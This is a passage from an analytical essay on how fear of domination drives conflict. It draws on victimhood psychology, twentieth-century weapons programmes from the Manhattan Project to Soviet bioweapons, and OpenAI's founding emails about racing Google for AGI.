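where *n* is the number by which wars must exceed peaceful periods to push trust below the threshold. With *λ* at 10% and *n* at 2, the chance is about 1%. A single accidental war reduces *n* to 1 and raises the chance to 11%.

The two models differ in what people remember. In *Cycles of Conflict*, a generation that sees fighting doesn't know how it began, so it eventually gives the other group the benefit of the doubt. In *War Signals*, people remember every war, and their trust stops changing after the last informative one. Rohner and colleagues also consider what happens if a group's character can change, as when the descendants of the Vikings became peaceful Scandinavians. Old wars then become a poorer guide to the present, and long periods of war can give way to more peaceful ones. A conflict is therefore more likely to become permanent if people remember what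 a rival did and believe the rival can never change.

Civil wars tend to recur. Rohner and colleagues examined 174 countries between 1949 and 2008 in five-year periods. A country with a civil war in one period was 36 percentage points more likely than other countries to have one in the next. The gap was still 30 points after they allowed for income, democracy, ethnic make-up and several other differences. Distrust may be part of the reason, but wars also leave behind cheap weapons that make the next one easier to fight. In a much smaller sample, countries where more people thought others were trustworthy had fewer later wars, though the researchers don't claim that trust caused the difference.

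### What people learn from past harm

In both models, people draw sensible conclusions from whatever they remember. Psychologists have examined what people actually conclude, mainly by studying collective victimhood, a group's shared belief that another group has deliberately and unjustly harmed it.

*The Shadows of the Past* (Schori-Eyal, Klar and colleagues, 2017) begins with two Israelis who took opposite lessons from the Holocaust. Reuven Moshkovitz, a survivor and peace activist, thought it gave him a duty to protest the treatment of people in Gaza. The writer Chaim Shein recalled that his father and other survivors of Dachau swore "never again" and went to Israel so that nobody could attack Jews again.

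Schori-Eyal and colleagues used questionnaires to measure both perpetual victimhood, which is seeing one's group as the constant victim of enemies who all want to destroy it, and fear of victimising, which is worrying that one's group might treat others as its worst enemies had treated it. Among 412 Jewish Israelis, those who scored higher on perpetual victimhood were more inclined to think their group could do anything to defend itself. People who thought so accepted more civilian deaths when choosing a missile to kill a Palestinian militant. Fear of victimising had the opposite association. The pattern was similar among 215 students during an Israeli ground operation in Gaza, even after the researchers controlled for religion, political views and attachment to the nation.

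Another of their studies surveyed 149 people in Northern Ireland, most of them students. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on perpetual victimhood scored about half a standard deviation lower on willingness to forgive and reconcile, a large difference for a survey of attitudes. People with a greater fear of victimising were more willing to reconcile, but this association was much weaker, at 0.16 of a standard deviation.

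Two smaller studies suggest how a belief in perpetual victimhood could sustain itself. Schori-Eyal and colleagues gave 94 Jewish-Israeli students four cards, each describing a clash in the West Bank, and asked them to arrange the cards in the most plausible order. Palestinians were harmed in two of the clashes and Israelis in the other two. Students with a stronger sense of perpetual victimhood tended to put the Palestinian attacks first, as though the Palestinians had started the fighting. The association was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a normal group keeps fighting because it believes the other side started the fighting.

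In the other study, 138 students read about a family whose home was hit by a missile or rocket. The family was Israeli for some and Palestinian for others, but the details were otherwise the same. An hour later, students with a strong sense of perpetual victimhood answered about one fewer of 13 questions correctly if the family was Palestinian. The other students showed no such gap. The result was only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people who feel most wronged are the least likely to remember harm their own side has done.

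These studies can't establish that a sense of victimhood causes hostility, because people who already favour military action may adopt a view of history that justifies it. Experiments can avoid this problem by reminding some people of past harm and not others.

*Remembering Historical Victimization* (Branscombe, Wohl and Warner, 2016) draws on experiments that Wohl and Branscombe published in 2008. Jewish Canadians who were reminded of the Holocaust felt less collective guilt about their group's harmful actions towards Palestinians than those who were not. Americans felt less guilt about harm in Iraq after being reminded of the September 11th 2001 attacks or Pearl Harbor. Iraq had nothing to do with Pearl Harbor, so remembering an attack by one enemy seems to have reduced guilt about harming another. But feeling less guilt about past harm does not necessarily mean wanting to do more.

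Schori-Eyal and colleagues had some students read short texts about their group's many historical traumas, but this did not make them feel more like victims. *Collective Victimhood Beliefs and Conflict-related Attitudes* (Kljajic, Shelef and vanderWilden, 2025) combined 745 estimates from 103 articles and found that, on average, people with stronger beliefs in their group's victimhood held more hawkish views and were less willing to reconcile. Experiments found effects in the same direction as surveys, but the effects were consistently smaller, so surveys alone probably exaggerate how much a sense of victimhood changes people's views.

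People's beliefs about their group's suffering also matter more than whether their own relatives suffered. *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel* (Wayne, Damann and Fachter, 2023) surveyed 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of Holocaust survivors. Having a survivor in the family made little difference to attitudes towards other groups. This may be because schools and public ceremonies teach everyone the same history.

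Branscombe and colleagues observe that memories of the Holocaust tend to make Jewish people see Palestinians as a greater threat to their group's existence, even though Israel is far stronger militarily. A group with such memories might not feel safe at parity in AI, or even with a long lead. That would fit Mearsheimer's view that states can never be sure they have enough power, though the cause would be memory rather than the strategic logic he describes. But these studies measured guilt, forgiveness and support for military action, and did not test whether people who remember past harm want their group to dominate others.

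### Whether both sides retaliate

Each side in a long conflict often sees its own violence as a response and the other side's as unprovoked. Researchers have tested whether attacks by one side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict make attacks by the other more likely in the following days and weeks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite evidence from Edward Kaplan and colleagues (2005) that is consistent with a cycle of violence, but they also cite a study by David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman that questions it.

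*The Cycle of Violence?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2008) analysed deaths on both sides after the second Palestinian uprising began in September 2000. After Palestinians killed Israelis, Israeli forces killed more Palestinians in a regular, predictable pattern. Palestinian killings of Israelis showed no such pattern, which suggests that only the Israeli side was retaliating.

Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher (2010) disagreed in *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict*. They used a larger dataset and included nonlethal violence. Palestinian groups fired many more rockets after Israeli forces killed Palestinians. Israeli deaths also became more likely, although their number did not clearly rise. Counting only deaths had missed much of the Palestinian response, because most rockets don't kill anyone.

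The later result is more convincing about whether Palestinian groups responded, since a weaker side may try to retaliate and fail. It doesn't show why either side responded. An attack after a death could be revenge, an attempt to deter the next killing, or a planned operation that the death made easier to justify. The dispute shows how two sides can study the same months and each conclude that the other is violent by nature. Rivals in AI could make a similar mistake if each recorded the other's cyberattacks but overlooked how its own attacks were experienced by the other.

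### Fear that leaders manufacture

A sceptic could object that leaders who want to keep power may stir up these fears in ordinary people, in which case ambition causes the conflict and fear is only the means. Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast (1999) developed this argument in *The Rationality of Fear*, using the break-up of Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda as examples.

They asked why people would follow a leader whose policies were likely to bring war. In their account, a leader about to lose power risks little by provoking another group. Citizens see the violence that follows but can't tell who is to blame. They may suspect that their own leader provoked it, but if they are wrong and the other group really is dangerous, they could die, so supporting the leader can be reasonable. At the 83% threshold calculated earlier for a country that fears domination, a citizen who was 80% sure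 that the threat was invented would still want to arm.

In Serbia, Slobodan Milošević kept power as communism collapsed by presenting himself as the protector of Serbs in other republics. His posturing frightened Croats. According to the political scientist Barry Posen, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, this helped push Croatia into discriminating against its Serb minority and adopting a national symbol associated with the Ustasha, the fascist movement that had murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs during the Second World War. Serbs who had doubted Milošević now had evidence that he might be right.

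Fear that a leader stirs up at home can also spread abroad. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report a study by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2011) of nationalist radio from Serbia that was meant for Serbs but also reached some Croatians. Croatians who received the broadcasts were more nationalistic and more supportive of actions against Serbs than those who did not.

In Rwanda, the Hutu-led government faced a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles from 1990, and in 1993 it signed a peace agreement that would have stripped its hardliners of much of their power. Extremists warned Hutus that the Tutsi meant to rule them again, as a Tutsi monarchy had done under colonial rule. This became easier to believe in October 1993, when soldiers from neighbouring Burundi's Tutsi-dominated army murdered that country's first elected Hutu president. In 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a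 million Tutsi. The vast majority of the victims were civilians who posed none of the danger the extremists had described.

The objection is right about many leaders. A ruler who needs an enemy to stay in office would look for another if the first one disappeared, so by the test of removing the threat, that ruler is not a security seeker. But the fear of such leaders' followers still matters. Milošević and the Rwandan extremists appealed to fear because it worked, and it worked better where people remembered real massacres or subjection. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can also include such leaders. They point out that *π* may stand for provocateurs who gain from conflict, and the mathematics stays the same.

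Leaders probably can't create such fear overnight. Reminders of past harm had weak effects in experiments, which suggests that a few speeches about old wrongs change few minds. In Yugoslavia and Rwanda, people heard the message repeatedly while the other side was arming or fighting. A government that wanted its citizens to fear a rival's AI would likewise find this easier if the rival kept doing things that looked threatening.

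### Victims who don't retaliate

Many groups that have suffered terrible harm never seek revenge, let alone domination. France and Germany became close partners after three wars in seventy years, and the 1998 Good Friday Agreement largely ended decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Researchers who study victimhood mostly work in places with current or recent conflict, so they see less of the groups that moved on.

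The effect of past suffering on conflict seems to depend heavily on how a group describes it. Kljajic and colleagues distinguish between seeing a group's suffering as unlike anyone else's and seeing it as connected with the suffering of others. People who take the first view are more hawkish and more willing to exclude outsiders, while those who take the second are generally more open to reconciliation. The same history can therefore support either restraint or aggression, so memory alone can't predict which a country will choose. *The Shadows of the Past* suggests that people worry about becoming oppressors only if they believe their group is strong enough to do serious harm. If so, a country with a growing lead in AI might become more wary of its own power as well as more able to use it.

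Some victims also become more helpful to others. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, cites research in which victims of violence were more supportive of refugees, and descendants of displaced people in Greece and the United States showed a similar openness. These cases don't appear to be typical. Barceló reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries and found that wartime violence led people to join more social groups but did not make them more trusting or altruistic. An influential 2016 review of 16 papers had concluded that war tends to make survivors more cooperative.

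It did make them more hostile towards their former enemies and more attached to their own side, and these effects did not depend on how long ago the conflict had ended. There was little sign that they became more hostile towards groups that had taken no part. If older memories work the same way, China's memory of a "century of humiliation" should make it warier of the countries that humiliated it than of foreigners in general. The kindness that some victims show to refugees is also weak evidence of how they would treat the group that harmed them, which is the relationship that matters when former enemies compete.

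## What states did when they feared a rival's weapon

Archives and participants' recollections show what governments did in the last century when they feared a rival's weapon. The questions for each case are what the government feared, whether it was right, what it did, and whether it stopped when the threat went away. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, comes closest to a clean test of the last question, because Germany, the rival it was racing, turned out to have no bomb and then surrendered.

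### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Several of the physicists most alarmed by the news had fled to America from Hitler and his allies. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, helped by the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt approved uranium research that October because he thought the United States could not risk Hitler being the only one to have such bombs.

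Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, set out the reasoning most clearly. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that about a pound of separated uranium might be enough for a bomb. They had no information that Germany was building one and thought it quite possible that nobody there had had the idea. But they argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, that the best reply to it would be the threat of another, and that it would be too late to start once Britain knew Germany had one. They therefore urged Britain to begin at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the weapon. The possibility of a German bomb was enough to make them want parity urgently.

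Their fear was reasonable in 1940. Germany had begun a secret uranium programme the year before, and the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* judges that Werner Heisenberg's reactor experiments that autumn were comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York. Then in January 1941 the German physicist Walter Bothe made an error that led his colleagues to rule out graphite, a cheap material for controlling a chain reaction. By mid-1941 they were pessimistic about any sort of bomb. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret, so the Germans couldn't discover the mistake by reading journals. They never produced a chain reaction, as Fermi did in December 1942, but the Allies couldn't see how badly they were doing. In August 1943 the committee that oversaw the American project still warned that Germany might get a bomb first if the war dragged on.

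The Allies also tried to stop the German programme. British commandos, Norwegian resistance fighters and American aircraft all attacked the plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, which its reactors needed. Since the countries were already at war, these attacks carried much less risk than sabotage would in peacetime.

Fear of Germany was never the only motive. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told him in March 1942 that the bomb might decide the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy built one first. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the Target?*, used declassified papers to show that senior officials discussed a target as early as May 1943. They favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific, because Japan would be less able than Germany to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. The scientists did not know about these discussions. Hans Bethe led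 the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He told Makhijani half a century later that he was amazed to learn of them.

In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany's bomb program had not got beyond research and development. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The first American test was eight months away. Makhijani writes that the discovery "made no difference", and the American bomb project sped up, according to a history from IEER, the research institute he led. Some doubt remained until April 1945, when the team captured most of Germany's uranium. The American work continued after Germany surrendered in May.

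One reason was the money already spent. At times the project used more of the government's highest-priority supply orders than all other programmes combined, and members of Congress wanted to know what it was for. James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". The United States also still had a war to win against Japan.

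Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, did stop work on the bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He said in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989) that he had joined only because he feared a German bomb. When he saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, he realised that Germany, fighting for survival with far less to spare, was very unlikely to succeed. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words.

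The museum calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. In *Rotblat Account*, he says the reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Few had a chance to hear his argument, because the security officers who let him go forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

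By the test of removing the threat, Rotblat was a security seeker but the project as a whole was not. The test is imperfect here because a government that wanted only to end the war with Japan quickly also had a reason to finish the bomb. Still, the programme that began from fear of Germany continued after that fear was gone. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for striking first. An AI project that staff joined to keep a rival from winning could change purpose in the same way, and secrecy would make the change harder for them to notice.

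### The Soviet crash programme

The American bomb then frightened the Soviet Union. Stalin had known about the research for years. A British report that judged a bomb feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, but nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian says the project's leaders were still asking for only another 400 people in May 1945.

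The Soviet Union expanded its atomic bomb project after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, a decree of the State Defense Committee (1945) put Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee to build a bomb and ordered more spying on atomic work abroad. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946), made the following January by the project's chief scientist, record Stalin's instruction to work "on a Russian scale". By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

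In Holloway's account, Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to dictate the terms of the peace. He did not expect them to attack soon. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years off. This is a clear case of fear of domination, and the fear was largely accurate. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, saw the bomb as a way to put pressure on Moscow.

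Stalin's first aim was to catch up. In a 1946 resolution, the USSR Council of Ministers planned the first two Soviet bombs as analogues of the two American designs, one of which spies had described in detail. His second aim was to show that nobody could intimidate him. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explains that Stalin became harder to deal with because he expected any concession to invite further demands. That policy included the blockade of West Berlin, which helped bring about NATO, an alliance against him.

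The Americans had meanwhile tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to the Soviets, and American bombers had attacked a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence knew about both. The shortage caused near panic in Moscow, but in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and the Soviet Union eventually got all the uranium it needed.

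Nobody can know whether Stalin would have stopped if the threat had disappeared, because it never did. The physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb before using it might lead to joint control. Holloway was sympathetic to that view when he began his research but came to doubt it. He believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, though he thinks more openness might have made relations less hostile. Stalin was also imposing obedient governments on eastern Europe, which suggests he wanted more than safety. Fear explains why the programme became so urgent in August 1945 better than it explains why he wanted a bomb at all.

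### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected, according to Houghton. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) recalls that most atomic scientists had predicted the Soviets would need four or five years. They took four years and six weeks from the first American test. But the scientists' forecast had been forgotten or had never reached Congress, and the physicist Edward Teller and his allies called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

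The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years. In response to the fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the majority argued that an American one would not deter the Soviets from building theirs, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report asked for more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield. The panel wanted enough strength to deter an attack but saw no need to have every weapon the Soviets might have. Two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all countries to pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought other countries could probably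 detect a test even without inspectors.

Supporters replied that Soviet success was only a matter of time. According to York, they thought restraint would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued that the Soviets would not hesitate to build the weapon and that the United States should build it first. President Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, but he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would go ahead.

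The supporters were right about the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon seriously for years, and both governments gave it high priority at about the same time. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

The supporters were less convincing about the danger of coming second. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. Two weeks later it tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and enough to destroy a large city. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable hydrogen bomb until 1955. Even if it had finished first, it would have faced devastating retaliation. In terms of the trust dilemma's payoff table, the supporters probably judged the other side's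 likely behaviour correctly but put far too low a value on holding back alone, and that error was enough to make people who wanted safety demand a lead.

### The missile gap

American officials who feared a missile gap were wrong about the Soviet weapons themselves. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many he could have.

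| Date of American estimate | Soviet missiles able to reach the United States |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 during 1960 and 500 during 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Usual historical figure for 1961 | About 4 |

The early figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if it tried. President Eisenhower doubted them, partly because U-2 spy planes had photographed no large deployment, but the flights were secret and covered only part of the country. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the gap did not exist, and satellite photographs confirmed this in September 1961.

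The build-up continued regardless, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball traces these numbers largely to bargaining among the White House, the armed forces and Congress. Some generals had asked for several thousand Minutemen during the bargaining. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

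Khrushchev's boasts had therefore helped produce the American lead he feared. He tried to narrow it in 1962 by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. His successors built many more long-range missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more of them on land than the United States did. A company that exaggerates its AI progress to impress investors may frighten its rivals in the same way, even if it doesn't intend to.

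### Biological weapons after the treaty

President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons in 1969. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax.

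Many of those people believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had taken this for granted. The United States had contributed to this mistaken belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme, apparently to make the Soviets waste money.

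In December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation that inspected former American weapons sites, and he found that the work had ended long before. Like Rotblat, he gave up his own work when the reason for it disappeared. He soon resigned and moved to the United States, while the institution he left looked for ways to keep going. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation's report to accuse the Americans. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end.

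Fear only partly explains the Soviet programme. Ambitious biologists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military promise, and the programme brought these biologists money that ordinary research did not. Some leaders may also have known that the evidence against the Americans was thin. But because the treaty had no inspections, people who sincerely believed the accusation had no way to find out that it was wrong, and everyone else could use it as an excuse for the programme. The same would be true of a secret AI project under an agreement that nobody could check.

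### Why the United States did not strike first

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States alone had the bomb and knew that its monopoly would end. Preventive wars usually arise in this situation, because a rival that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. Some Americans wanted to use force while the monopoly lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found that such ideas were more common among officials and military officers than historians had supposed.

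Truman rejected calls for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, partly because he lacked the means for a decisive blow. The American stockpile held 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), written when the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but still had a large lead, judged that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender. It also argued that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would damage the country morally.

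This state came closer to a decisive strategic advantage than any other has, and it used that advantage to bargain rather than conquer. That counts against the idea that fear drives every strong state to crush a future rival while it can. The case is less reassuring about AI, because if a government believed that an advanced system could disarm its rivals at little risk, it would no longer have a military reason to hold back, only a moral one.

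### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were old rivals under military rule when they began to develop nuclear technology that could have led to bombs. Both stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly worked on enriching uranium. Each had reason to wonder whether the other was seeking a bomb, although historians have found no proof that either government firmly decided to build one.

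Argentina and Brazil improved their relations gradually. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In 1983, when Argentina was about to announce that it could enrich uranium, its president told Brazil's beforehand. Brazil did the same before its own announcement in 1987. By then both countries had civilian presidents, who toured each other's most sensitive plants. In 1991 the two governments renounced nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

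Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler (2015) interviewed many of the surviving participants for *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. The participants recalled fearing a neighbour's bomb less than outsiders had assumed, and a shared resentment of the rich countries that were trying to restrict their technology. Both countries were also short of money, and they had not fought each other since the 1850s. The case shows that rivals can stop before a race takes hold, though conditions were much easier than those between Washington and Moscow. The two countries began reassuring each other before democracy returned and more than a decade before formal inspections.

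### How rarely fear leads to attack

Pre-emptive wars are less common than the well-known cases can make them seem. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter suggests that leaders hold back partly because striking first loses them sympathy and support abroad.

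His count excludes wars fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, which are harder to identify and probably more common. It also includes only wars that happened, so it can't show how often a frightened government in a crisis decides to strike. Still, it seems at odds with the laboratory games in which a third or half of the players attacked a stranger, though those players didn't have to fear reprisal.

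For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Governments considered attacks more often than they carried them out. The United States in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union in 1969 both considered striking China's programme, but neither did. The attacks were concentrated in a few bitter rivalries, and many came during wars already under way, including the raids on Norway's heavy water plant and the strikes that Iran and Iraq made on each other's reactors in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attack was more likely when the two countries had recently fought, when their interests diverged widely, and when the country seeking the weapon was highly autocratic.

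### What frightened states usually do

| Case | Was the fear accurate? | Main response | What happened when the threat faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Reasonable in 1940, wrong later | Match Germany, then finish first | The work continued |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Largely | Catch up | The threat did not fade |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes about Soviet plans, less so about the danger | Keep a lead | The threat did not fade |
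| Missile gap | No | Build a large lead | The build-up continued |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Match an imagined programme | The work continued into the 1990s |
| American atomic monopoly | Yes | Build more bombs and wait | The threat grew |
| Argentina and Brazil | Partly | Keep pace, then inspect each other | Both gave up the option of a bomb |

Keeping pace has been the most common of the four responses open to a frightened group. Frisch and Peierls wanted a counter-threat, Stalin wanted a copy of the American bomb, and the Soviet biologists thought they were matching a secret American programme. Rich states that couldn't see what their rival was doing went further and built a lead. States often tried to stop a rival by hoarding uranium or by sabotage in wartime, but they rarely attacked openly in peacetime. None of these governments built its weapon mainly to dominate all its rivals,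 although some officials, such as Groves, would have welcomed the chance.

These cases probably overstate how readily fear leads to arms, because historians write more about programmes that went ahead than about those that didn't. Sweden studied an atomic bomb for years and gave up the idea in the 1960s. West Germany and Japan had strong reasons to fear the Soviet Union but relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs.

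The historical record supports the claim that fear can make a group seek a terrible weapon it would not otherwise have sought. It gives much less support to the claim that the group will then seek dominance. But most of these states could safely stop at parity, because a second country with atomic bombs cancelled much of the first one's advantage. With superintelligence, stopping at parity might not be an option.

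## Fear of domination among the AI companies

Sam Altman first suggested what became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American atomic bomb project. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, reproduces this message and others that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

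The founders wrote these emails to one another, which makes them better evidence of motive than a speech or press release. But the founders were also bargaining over money and control, and OpenAI published some of the messages to defend itself against Musk.

### A counterweight to Google

In 2015 the leading AI laboratory was DeepMind, a London company run by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google since 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified in court in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called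 him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He had therefore wanted an open-source non-profit, which he saw as the opposite of Google.

At first the founders hoped for a balance of power. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, suggested in March 2016 that if many AI agents had roughly equal abilities, they could keep any bad actor in check. Even then, the founders did not plan to spread control very widely. Altman had proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious.

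In the 16 months to July 2017, OpenAI's aim moved from parity to a lead, as the claim about fear would predict. Another founder, Ilya Sutskever, had concluded that progress depended on running large experiments quickly, which required better chips. His list of what OpenAI needed included the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that one chip then in development would bring OpenAI almost level with Google and that exclusive access to another would put it far ahead. The rising cost of keeping up seems to have prompted the change, since Sutskever's memo contains no new evidence about what Google intended.

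That same month, Musk forwarded a news report on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He said this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and replied that OpenAI should add a for-profit company in 2018 and later become a government project.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders soon began to fear one another. OpenAI (2024) recounts that, in these negotiations, Musk demanded majority ownership of the planned for-profit company, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk described milder terms in his own email. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

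Sutskever and Brockman did not believe this would hold. On 20 September 2017 they told Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so they argued that it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They accepted that he didn't intend to keep absolute control, but expected him to change his mind once the company was close to AGI. This is a commitment problem, because Musk could not make a believable promise about what he would do with power he didn't yet have. By Sutskever and Brockman's reasoning, Hassabis could not make one either.

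The same email also discusses other motives. Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to neglect the question of who would be in control.

Musk ended the talks that day. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. He left the board the next month. Brockman had answered him with the Cold War slogan "better red than dead", meaning that living under communism was preferable to nuclear war. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Like Arthur Compton during the Second World War, he preferred losing to a catastrophe, so by his own account he would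 give way if the race became too dangerous.

In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a promise would conflict little with the goals of a company that feared only that the wrong group would win, but much more with those of a company that wanted to win for its own sake.

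### Anthropic and xAI

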